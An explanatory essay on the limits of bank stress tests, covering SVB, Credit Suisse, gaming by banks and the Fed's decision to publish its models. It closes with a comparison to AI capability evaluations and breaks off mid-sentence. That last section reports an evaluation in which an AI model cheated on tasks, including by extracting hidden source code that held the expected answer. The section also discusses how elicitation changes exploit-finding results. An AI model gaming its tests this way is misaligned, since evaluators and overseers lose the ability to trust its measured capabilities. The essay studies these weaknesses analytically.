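Large American banks survived the recession of 2020, but rising interest rates caused one of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), to fail on 10 March 2023. Nine days later, the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS. SVB and Credit Suisse had both met their capital requirements.

### How Silicon Valley Bank lost its deposits

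SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. These clients raised unusually large amounts of money in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of it at SVB, which tripled in size in two years. The bank put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, securities made up 55% of SVB's assets, compared with 25% at similar banks. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at those banks.

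The bonds carried little risk of default, but their value depended on interest rates. A bond that pays 2% is worth less once new bonds pay 4%, and the loss is larger the longer the holder must wait for repayment. If $D$ is the bond's duration (roughly, the average wait in years) and $\Delta y$ is the change in market rates, the change in its price $P$ is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx -D \times \Delta y$$

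SVB had classified most of its bonds, roughly $91 billion, as "held to maturity". These had a duration of 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in market rates lowered their value by about 6.2%. That was a loss of about $5.6 billion, or two fifths of SVB's common equity.

These losses did not affect the capital ratio. Accounting rules allow a bank to value bonds at cost if it intends to keep them until they mature, and SVB had also opted out of deducting losses on its other bonds from its regulatory capital. It reported a ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, two points above the average for similar banks. Deducting the losses on the other bonds would have lowered it to 10.4%, the Federal Reserve calculates. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the losses on the held-to-maturity bonds above $15 billion. Assuming the same tax relief on both sets of losses, and with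 amounts in billions of dollars, the ratio would have been about

$$\frac{13.7 - 1.9 - 11.1}{113} \approx 0.6\%$$

At market prices, SVB had lost nearly all its equity. But this calculation leaves out the value of deposits that pay little or no interest, which rises with interest rates because borrowing elsewhere would cost the bank more. The bank keeps this advantage only while depositors stay. SVB may have been solvent if they stayed and insolvent if they left, which gave uninsured depositors a good reason to withdraw before others did.

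On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 85% of SVB's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

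### Would the Federal Reserve's test have caught it?

SVB had not yet taken the supervisory stress test when it failed. The Dodd-Frank Act originally required the test for banks with more than $50 billion of assets, and under that rule SVB would have taken its first in 2020. SVB's chief executive was among the bankers who lobbied Congress to raise the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose to test most of these banks every two years. SVB crossed $100 billion in June 2021, but the rules gave it a transition period, so its first test was due in 2024.

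The first fault was that the Federal Reserve did not test SVB. Two others would have remained if it had. The scenario did not include a sharp rise in interest rates, and the test measured capital, whereas SVB failed because it lost its deposits.

Testing SVB from 2020 would probably not have exposed its interest-rate risk. In the severe scenario for 2022, Treasury rates fell and stayed very low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Falling rates raise the value of long-dated bonds, so SVB's bonds, the source of its largest risk, would have appeared to strengthen the bank.

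Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), who work for the American Bankers Association, a trade body, explain in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland* why the scenario took this form. The Federal Reserve built its scenarios by starting from a rise in unemployment and setting the other variables to fit. Since 1948, unemployment and short-term interest rates have tended slightly to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.10, or −0.20 excluding the years after 2008), so a scenario built this way was unlikely to include a sharp rise in rates. But unemployment and rates have sometimes risen together, and the correlations are weak, so the choice of a single scenario mattered more than these correlations.

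Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, another industry body, argued that SVB would not necessarily have needed more capital if the Federal Reserve had also tested it against rising rates, because the extra interest it earned would have offset some of its losses. Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, told Congress that Covas "may have been talking his book, but he has a point". The losses on the held-to-maturity bonds would also not have counted against regulatory capital.

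SVB's own forecasts in 2022 cast doubt on the extra interest, however. In the first half of the year the bank expected to gain from higher rates, but by October it was projecting a fall in its interest income. A model that assumed depositors would stay and accept low interest on their deposits could have been wrong in the same way.

Rosengren and Comati (2026) are more optimistic in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, arguing that any stress test that assumed much higher interest rates, or liquidity rules that exposed the risk of a run, would probably have forced SVB to change its business. They don't estimate what capital ratio such a test would have shown, so their conclusion depends on supervisors acting on the weakness the test revealed even if the projected ratio stayed above the minimum.

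Feldberg prefers an international standard for interest-rate risk that US regulators helped develop but never adopted. It measures how much a rate shock would reduce the present value of a bank's assets, including bonds that the accounts show at cost, minus its debts. A bank is an outlier if the fall exceeds 15% of its Tier 1 capital. SVB disclosed that a rise of two percentage points would have reduced this value by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. SVB's figures are percentages of the value itself, not of Tier 1 capital, but the 2021 figure is so high that SVB would almost certainly have been an outlier. This is probably the best evidence that a simple, available measure could have revealed the risk in time.

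Even this measure depends on an assumption about how long depositors will stay. SVB had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk.

### The liquidity test that SVB failed

Correcting the third fault means testing whether a bank can find enough cash in a run. The main international rule for this is the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. A reduced version of the rule was due to apply to SVB later in 2023, and SVB would have met it in every month of the year before it failed. Under the full version, which would have applied without the changes of 2018 and 2019, SVB would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023.

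That is about a third of what depositors withdrew on 9 March. SVB would not have survived the run even if it had met the full rule, although Feldberg thinks that meeting it would probably have led the bank to choose different funding or more liquid assets.

SVB had to run its own liquidity stress tests from the third quarter of 2022, and it failed them repeatedly. Managers planned to arrange more funding but had not finished by March 2023. They also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests, which hid part of the problem. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" and kept its liquidity rating at satisfactory. The Federal Reserve later concluded in its review that the shortfall had violated Fed rules and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

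Better test design can't solve this problem for the argument from precedent. The test covered the right risk, and its result was a broadly correct warning about eight months before the failure, but nobody enforced it. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

SVB's history also offers some evidence on whether stress tests discipline banks. The law required SVB to run its own annual capital stress test from 2014 to 2018. Rosengren and Comati show that its uninsured deposits stayed close to the 99th percentile of regional banks for the ten years before it failed. The bank also began moving bonds into the held-to-maturity category in 2014. Five years of testing evidently did not lead it to reduce these exposures. The tests may have left out a sharp rise in interest rates. If so, managers had little reason to respond, which would confirm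 that a test disciplines a bank mainly on the risks it includes.

### Credit Suisse

Supervisors in both Switzerland and the United States had tested Credit Suisse. The Swiss National Bank ran stress tests with its own models, and FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, gave Credit Suisse scenarios to run itself. The bank's American subsidiaries had recently passed the Federal Reserve's test, according to Hrung and Rothenberg. They presume that Credit Suisse also passed the Swiss tests, but FINMA did not publish its scenarios or results, so the public had no recent Swiss pass or fail result or stressed capital ratio to examine.

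Credit Suisse lost the confidence of many clients after a series of scandals and large losses, including losses from the 2021 collapses of two business partners, Archegos and Greensill. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) says that the bank met its capital requirements and held comfortable liquidity buffers in the summer of 2022. A Swiss Parliament inquiry describes "massive liquidity outflows" in early October, when the authorities switched to crisis mode. At the end of the year, the bank reported a capital ratio of 14.1%. The American bank failures in March 2023 brought a second wave of withdrawals, which clients could make online.

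On 19 March UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for $3.25 billion. The Swiss government invoked emergency powers and promised billions in public money to cover possible UBS losses (Swissinfo). The country's president later told parliament that without intervention Credit Suisse would "in all likelihood" have defaulted (Malay Mail, 2023).

In June 2023 the Swiss National Bank wrote that the cause of Credit Suisse's crisis was not "a macroeconomic shock, as assumed in the SNB's stress scenarios", as The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023) reported. A recession scenario assumes that a bank's management and reputation stay the same. Testing against more severe recessions would not have helped much, because clients were leaving Credit Suisse over its own conduct.

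The bank's capital was also weaker than its ratio suggested. It raised four billion francs in new equity in November 2022, but about half of this was lost, according to finews, which cites the central bank's report. Part of the bank's core capital was expected tax savings, which are useful only if the bank makes a profit. FINMA says the parent company, which held the foreign subsidiaries, was the weakest part of the group, partly because the law required FINMA to relax requirements for the parent. FINMA has also accepted criticism that a concession on how the parent calculated its capital had no limit in time or amount (FINMA's annual report for 2024).

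Supervisors knew about many of Credit Suisse's problems. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, listed 382 points that needed action, and classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical. This work did not restore confidence in the bank. FINMA wants wider powers, including the power to impose fines, which it lacked.

### Did the tests fail, or did people ask too much of them?

One reading, as with Dexia, is that the tests served their purpose, which Tarullo describes as measuring capital in a hypothetical downturn. SVB never received a pass, and Credit Suisse did not face the recessions in its scenarios, so neither failure shows that a projection was wrong. The Federal Reserve's review mostly blames factors other than the tests. In his covering letter, Barr called SVB's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and criticised the supervisors for not acting forcefully enough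 (Federal Reserve (2023)).

But supervisors have described the purpose of stress tests more broadly than Tarullo does. Barr (2025) says in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* that they are meant to ensure that a bank "could continue to operate and support the economy even in times of stress". A bank that loses its depositors can't do that. By this standard, the programme failed even if its equations were correct, because it excluded SVB and tested the other banks for falling interest rates.

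Just before Credit Suisse collapsed, FINMA announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, evidently to calm clients and investors. The statement was accurate, but it concerned the ordinary rules, not a stress test. The Swiss National Bank later concluded that meeting capital requirements is necessary but not sufficient for confidence (Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank wants more resilience after Credit Suisse crash*). It added that under stress, regulatory measures are "relatively narrow and may delay corrective action" (quoted by Investment International).

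The narrower reading is fair to the people who built the models but a less convincing defence of the system, because depositors at both banks, as at Banco Popular, had reason to doubt the capital itself. A capital measure that included SVB's bond losses would have shown the danger months before the run.

### What had changed by 2026

The first fault partly remains. The Federal Reserve still appears to test the smaller banks in the group only every second year, which would explain the ten extra banks in 2026. A bank of SVB's size can therefore change a great deal between tests.

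The main response to the second fault came in 2024, when the Federal Reserve introduced exploratory scenarios, which the Bank of England and the ECB were already using. The Fed's scenarios show how banks would fare under different shocks, but the results do not affect the stress capital buffer. *The American way*, a Risk.net article, describes a new scenario with rising interest rates, intended to close the gap that SVB's failure had exposed, and reports that bankers were divided over the scenario.

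When a scenario doesn't affect capital requirements, supervisors can try something unusual without making those requirements jump from year to year. They also have less reason to avoid a scenario that might embarrass an important bank. But SVB's liquidity tests had already shown that a bad result achieves little when nobody acts on it. The 2026 scenario that counted towards banks' results was again a recession.

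The third fault also remains, since the Federal Reserve's main test still measures capital. This might not matter if other supervisors reliably checked funding and management. However, Barr warned in November 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its central supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026 and had weakened its ratings of large banks. He opposed these changes, so his account is not neutral. Still, anyone who defends a narrow capital test by pointing to other supervision has to show that this supervision is adequate.

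Switzerland has done more about funding. FINMA planned to use more bank-run scenarios and to apply the lessons of Credit Suisse when setting special liquidity requirements for the most important banks from January 2024. The government later proposed stricter valuation of assets such as expected tax savings and software, but decided against raising capital requirements generally, according to FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis*.

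Rosengren and Comati compared American banks' exposures in 2025 with those just before SVB failed. Many of the same banks still had the highest shares of uninsured deposits or of held-to-maturity bonds, at similar levels. They found no bank that combined both exposures as SVB had, but warn against taking much comfort from this, because the next crisis may begin with a different shock.

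## Gaming, secrecy and the Federal Reserve's decision to publish its models

A bank that games a stress test gets a better result without reducing its risk. People who defend an inaccurate test for its effect on banks' conduct are assuming that banks can't do this. For years the Federal Reserve tried to limit gaming by keeping the details of its models secret. In October 2025 it published them, and in September 2026 it made publication and public comment a permanent part of the test.

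### Hedges that worked only in the test

Barr gives the clearest example of gaming. In the late 2010s some banks began to buy "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These short-term contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Suppose the example bank, with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and a projected net loss of 35, buys a three-month contract for 0.2. The contract pays 20 if share prices halve, as they do in the scenario, so the model credits the bank with 20. Ignoring the contract's cost, the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5. Adding 0.5 points for dividends gives 2.0, so the 2.5% floor applies. The bank now needs a capital ratio of 7.0% instead of 8.5%, and it can pay an extra 15 to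 its shareholders.

In a real recession, share prices might take a year or more to halve. The first contract would expire without paying, and by then nobody would sell another one for 0.2. Barr says that maintaining such hedges would become prohibitively expensive as the economy turned down. The example bank would then suffer the full loss of 35. If it had held only the 7.0% that the rule required, it would end at 3.0% after paying its dividends, below the 4.5% minimum. Without the hedge, it would have started with 8.5% and ended exactly at the minimum.

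The hedge would pay in a sudden crash, but it was a mistake to count a three-month contract as protection against a two-year recession.

Keeping the models secret did little to prevent this. A bank only had to know that the scenario would be a deep recession, and the Federal Reserve had said so publicly since 2013. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. He doesn't name the banks or give a total, and he was arguing against publication at the time. But he ran the Federal Reserve's supervision from 2022, so he was in a good position to know.

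### Capital that came and went

Banks can also make their accounts look better for the day a test begins. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios and cut their dividends more than untested banks did in the quarter when a test started. They reversed both changes in the following quarters.

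Such evidence only partly counts against the premise that the tests improved banks' conduct. Common equity ratios at the tested banks more than doubled after 2009, so these temporary increases came on top of a lasting one. Tested banks are also much larger than untested ones and may have had other reasons to time their dividends differently.

The trick is less useful now than it was under CCAR, when starting with more capital directly helped a bank pass. The stress capital buffer depends on how far the capital ratio falls. If the example bank delays a buyback of 10 and starts at 12% instead of 11%, its ratio still falls by 3.5 points and its buffer stays the same. A bank now gains more by briefly getting rid of assets on which the model projects high losses, or by buying a hedge.

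The new timetable could make it easier for banks to prepare their accounts for the test. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve published its proposed scenario in October 2025, and the test started from the banks' accounts at the end of December. The final scenario was much the same, so banks had about two months to adjust their accounts after seeing roughly what they would be tested on. The October proposal also included a change to the starting date of future tests. Using accounts from a date before the scenario is published would remove most of this opportunity.

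### Was gaming a small problem?

Nathan Barnard, who wrote the case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that banks gamed the tests relatively little. The known amounts support his view. The Federal Reserve says that common equity at the tested banks has grown by more than $1 trillion since 2009. If ten banks had each used hedges to avoid holding $5 billion, the total would be 5% of that increase.

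Known cases give only a lower limit on how much banks game the tests. A hedge that appears before the test and disappears afterwards is easy to recognise, but a bank that gradually makes more of the loans whose losses the model underestimates looks like a bank that has changed its business strategy. The evidence on whether banks copied the Federal Reserve's models is mixed.

Barnard and Barr disagree less than they seem to. Barnard was describing a period when the models were mostly secret, and he partly credited that secrecy for how little gaming there was. If he was right, that is a reason to share Barr's worry that gaming will grow once the models are public.

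### What secrecy prevents, and what it costs

A model can be right on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a severe recession, but the supervisor's model projects 6% for one and 14% for the other. If a bank that doesn't know this lends 100 of each, the model correctly projects a total loss of 20, because the errors cancel out.

If the bank knows the model, it can put all 200 into the loans with the 6% projection. The projected loss falls to 12 while the true loss is still 20. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000, the test now understates the fall in its capital ratio by 0.8 percentage points. Other banks can use the model the same way, so they may all hold the same kind of loans, whose losses the model underestimates.

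Secrecy can also hurt honest banks. Suppose a bank wants to make 200 of useful loans with a true loss rate of 10%. It can absorb a projected loss of 24 before it falls below its requirement, but it doesn't know whether the model will project a loss rate of 6% or 14%. At 14%, the projected loss would be 28, so the bank lends only about 171 to be safe, and some good borrowers get no loan.

Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, revealing the test leads to gaming, while hiding it can make banks avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier. In the example above, allowing the bank a projected loss of 28 would bring its lending back to 200. But an easier test also passes some banks that should have failed, so revealing part of the regulator's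 model is sometimes better. This is more likely when a capital shortfall would do little damage.

Their paper doesn't measure either drawback, so it doesn't establish how much the Federal Reserve should have revealed. It does show why the options shouldn't be limited to complete secrecy and complete openness. The Federal Reserve was already in between. It published descriptions of its models every year and phased in important changes over two years. Barr, who opposed publishing the rest, says that banks were "far from uninformed".

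The two sides also disagree about the extra capital that banks hold because they can't predict their test results. Banks usually keep a cushion, called a management buffer, above their requirement. If the example bank needs 8.5% this year but fears it will need 9.5% next year, it may hold 9.5% already. The bank sees the extra 10 of equity as a cost of secrecy, while Barr sees it as protection and expects banks to reduce it once the test is predictable. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who thinks the official requirement is too low has more reason to want the cushion.

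### The lawsuit

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would ask for comments on its models and scenarios and make capital requirements steadier. Bank trade groups sued it the same month, arguing that it should first release its models and scenarios as proposals for public comment.

The banks' claim depended on how the test was used. US agencies generally have to consult the public before they make binding rules, and since 2020 the test had helped set each bank's legal capital requirement. Barr says the legal reason for publishing the models would disappear if the results no longer determined the buffer, which is one reason he favours decoupling the two. This is a problem for the argument from precedent, which relies on tests with consequences, because in the US those consequences gave the banks grounds to demand that the Federal Reserve disclose its models.

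Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that Barr's alternative was poor policy and conflicted with the law and with what the Federal Reserve had promised a federal court, Banking Dive reported. The two sides had jointly asked the court to pause the case while the Federal Reserve changed its rules, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to base each bank's buffer on its last two tests instead of one. It also proposed that new buffers take effect on 1 January, a quarter later than before, to give banks more time to prepare. When it announced that year's capital requirements in August, it said it still planned to average the 2025 results with those from 2024 if the rule was adopted (Federal Reserve, 2025), but it had not finished the rule by the time of the next test.

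The Federal Reserve made the larger proposal in October 2025. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited comments until 22 January 2026 on the models' complete documentation and on a set of changes to the models. It also asked whether the models should be written into the regulations, which would be close to what OFHEO did with its test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

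In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027 to wait for public feedback on the models. It ran the 2026 test with largely unchanged models, according to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the projected fall in capital was the smallest since the 2020 reform.

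The final rules came on 30 September, and Barr cast the only vote against them. On 3 December the trade groups told the Ohio court that they were dropping the case (Hill (2026), in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The banks had largely got what they asked for, apparently without the court ruling on whether the law entitled them to it.

### What the final rules changed

One of the two rules requires the Federal Reserve to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Under the October proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish the scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish the final version by 15 February. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, says the final rules largely follow the proposals and settle which models it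 will use in 2027.

The same rule changes the test for banks with large trading businesses. Besides the recession, these banks face a "global market shock", a sudden change in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. They will now face two such shocks each year, and each bank's larger loss will count.

Testing banks against more than one shock should make gaming more expensive. A bank that has bet on falling interest rates might gain in a shock where rates fall, but a second shock where rates rise could reveal the danger. The bank could still hedge against both, since it will see drafts of the scenarios, but two hedges cost more than one and leave less of the original bet's profit.

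Under the other rule, the Federal Reserve will calculate a bank's buffer from the average of its last two test results, if the bank took part in both tests. Averaging will start in 2028, so that both results come from models on which the public has commented. The Federal Reserve expects the two rules together to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing the total.

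Averaging alone could account for that figure. If $x_t$ is a bank's result in year $t$, the change in its two-year average is

$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}$$

When results vary randomly around a steady level, two results are typically as far apart after two years as after one. A two-year average therefore changes each year by about half as much as a single result does. The 2.5% floor complicates the calculation for real buffers, but averaging would probably have given the banks most of the extra stability without showing them the models.

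Averaging also delays changes. The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio was 2.8 percentage points in 2024, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The two-year average was 2.3 for 2025 and 1.7 for 2026, so the averaged figure would have dropped by 0.6 points in 2026, while the single-year figure dropped by only 0.2. This is only an illustration, since different banks took part each year, but a bank's requirement can change in a year when its test result barely moves, because of a larger change the year before.

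### The case for publishing

The banks' complaint about volatility is partly justified. In 2025 the projected fall in capital was more than a third smaller than the year before, and the banks are very unlikely to have become that much safer in twelve months. For the example bank, a change of one percentage point in its buffer changes the equity it needs by 10. A bank deciding whether to make a ten-year loan wants to know how much capital the loan will require, and the Federal Reserve argues that better planning would help banks lend.

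Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the averaging proposal because "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." This is a good objection to telling banks exactly which recession to prepare for, but it is weaker against averaging, because a bank's capital requirement can change slowly even when the bank doesn't know the next scenario.

Fairness is a separate argument for publishing the models, because a secret equation can reduce what a bank may pay its shareholders, and the bank has little chance to show that the equation is wrong. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, said that waiting for comments before setting new buffers would let the Federal Reserve "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" (Federal Reserve). There is some sign that it listens to comments, since two weeks before the final vote Bowman described two provisions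 that it had added because of them (Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

Outside researchers, as well as banks, can find mistakes in a published model. Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's model and show its flaws because OFHEO had published it, but they did so only after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had failed. Publication makes outside criticism possible, but someone still has to do the work in time, and the supervisor has to act on it.

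The trade groups welcomed the final rules and said that openness and public participation had produced a better and more accurate test, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Barr's case against it

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects the comments to be one-sided. A bank will complain if the model overestimates its losses, but it has no reason to report an underestimate. It also gains little by reporting an error that helps a rival. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors it hears about, even a model that began with errors in both directions will gradually become too lenient.

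Suppose a model overestimates losses on five kinds of loan by 2 each and underestimates them on five others by 2 each, so its total is right. If banks get the overestimates corrected and nobody mentions the underestimates, each correction makes the model more accurate for one kind of loan, but the total ends up 10 too low. The Federal Reserve could avoid this by looking for the underestimates itself, but Barr doubts that it has enough staff for the new annual process.

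He says the shift towards leniency began before any comments arrived. The October package included new models for loan losses, trading losses and operational losses (those from events such as fraud or lawsuits). In the 2024 or 2025 test, these models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital.

One of his examples is that the new mortgage model no longer lets losses vary by region. Suppose that mortgages lose nothing until house prices have fallen by 20%, and then lose half a percentage point for each further point. If prices fall by 10% in one region and 50% in another of equal size, the losses are 0% and 15%, or 7.5% on average. A model that uses only the average price fall of 30% projects a loss of 5%. It misses a third of the loss because all of the loss comes from the worst-hit region, and averaging understates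 how far prices fell there.

The Federal Reserve replied that changes to its revenue model would largely offset the effect of the other changes. Barr doubted that this would last. The revenue model would use banks' own estimates of their income from fees and other sources besides interest, and banks that know this have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on improving its model of this income when it issued the final rules, so the size of the offset may still change.

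Barr also argues that the new process will make the models slow to change. He cites the February freeze as an early example, because the Federal Reserve kept old requirements while it waited for comments. That accurately describes 2026, but a freeze during the changeover doesn't prove that later updates will be slow. He also objects that the few model changes the Federal Reserve made for the 2026 test reduced its severity, and that it left out others that would have kept the test realistic.

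The 2026 scenario was also mild by past standards, he said. Unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, the lowest peak the Federal Reserve's guidelines normally allow. It was still a serious recession, with house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. But new limits on how the Federal Reserve can write scenarios could make them more alike from year to year, and banks can prepare for a familiar scenario without studying the models.

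Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, goes further than Barr. He called the test an increasingly hollow exercise and said the Federal Reserve should stop using it to set capital requirements. After passing the 2026 test, the large banks paid out a record amount in dividends and buybacks, exceeding the previous high set in 2019. They may have done so because they felt able to hold less spare capital, but high profits could also explain the record, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the new rules.

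### What later tests could show

Lower projected losses in 2027 would not settle the dispute, because Bowman could say the Federal Reserve had corrected mistakes, and Barr could say banks had gamed the test or persuaded the Federal Reserve to adopt a weaker model.

The best evidence would come from comparing the Federal Reserve's projections with those from the stress tests that the largest banks still have to run themselves. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model projects a 6% loss on one kind of loan while most banks expect 10%, and the reverse is true for another kind. If banks' holdings of the first kind grow much faster after October 2025, especially at banks close to their capital requirement, Barr is probably right about gaming. If the two grow at similar rates, he is probably wrong, or the effect is small. Demand for loans also changes for other reasons, so researchers would need to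 compare many kinds of loan.

The same data could show whether banks are becoming more alike. If Barr is right, their holdings will converge on the assets the models treat favourably. Convergence on other assets would be a different problem from the one he describes.

The Federal Reserve could check whether comments are one-sided by running each new version of its models on the same banks and the same scenario. It has already run the October models on the 2024 and 2025 tests. If nearly every change that follows a comment lowers the projected losses, that would support Barr's prediction. Bowman would have a strong answer if the new models also predicted ordinary loan losses better, including on loans where the old models had been too lenient. Some changes that raised capital requirements over the banks' objections would be even better evidence for her.

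The speed at which regulators update their models is easier to observe. OFHEO once changed its published model in about seven months. If the Federal Reserve finds a new risk in November, just after publishing its proposals, it may have to wait until the following autumn to propose a material change. A record of when supervisors first noticed each risk and when the model first included it would show how much such delays matter. Some of that record is confidential, so the Federal Reserve would have to publish it or let outside researchers use it.

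Quarterly accounts could reveal hedges and asset sales clustered around the test's starting date, and would show whether banks are shrinking their management buffers. Barr complained that the Federal Reserve admitted in its October proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital, so there is no official forecast to check.

Only a real recession could show whether the published models miss important losses, and by then it would be late to reverse the decision to publish them. The Federal Reserve could stop publishing new versions, but banks would still know the details of the old ones. Barr pointed out that those details would remain useful to banks until the models had changed materially.

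## AI capability tests in 2026 and the weaknesses they share

The Federal Reserve and the banks could project losses tens of billions of dollars apart for the same recession. Some bank tests left out the risk that later caused a bank to fail, and some rewarded banks for changes that only made them look safer. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have the same weaknesses, and the size of the resulting error is usually harder to estimate.

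### One system, three scores

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems on software tasks, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task would take a person, gives the tasks to the AI system, and calculates the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is different from how long the system itself runs. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, but it will fail about half of such tasks.

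METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

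One set of attempts can produce very different answers. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths.

| Task length | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate, cheating as failure | Success rate, cheating left out | Success rate, cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 70% |

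If the tester counts cheating as failure, the system's success rate drops below half at task lengths between 8 and 16 hours. If the tester excludes attempts that involved cheating, it drops below half between 16 and 32 hours, but only five attempts remain at the longest length. If the tester counts cheating as success, the system still completes 70% of the longest tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the test and the tester has to extrapolate.

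METR had similar problems with Sol and does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The figure of 270 hours is well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a system cheats, so the result depends on how METR writes the tasks as well as how it scores them.

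None of the three treatments is clearly right for judging danger. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But an attacker would value a system that can find and extract hidden code, so marking the attempt as a failure may understate the risk. Counting it as a success overstates Sol's ability to do long tasks, because Sol avoided the task instead of doing it. Testers can only mark down the cheating they detect, so the 11.3-hour figure may already include some undetected cheating.

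The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. In 2015 the Federal Reserve's projected loss for the largest banks was about a quarter higher than the banks' own. Hours and dollars aren't directly comparable, but an earlier result gives a sense of scale. METR had put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Sol's horizon is either about four times as long as that or more than a hundred times as long. (The group has since revised its tasks, so these ratios are rough.)

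METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, but it relies very little on the time-horizon test. The trend is also a poor guide to whether a new system departs from it, which is one of the things a capability test should find out.

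METR also had less access than a bank supervisor has. The Federal Reserve can require a bank to hand over data, whereas OpenAI chose what to share with METR and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

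Like a bank stress test, which covers only the scenario the supervisor chose, a capability test covers only the methods the testers tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure doesn't give an upper bound, because someone else might get the same system to do more with better elicitation.

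Its best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that help a model work through a task. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

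Simply repeating the original test would not have revealed this. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, the probability that it fails all of $n$ attempts is

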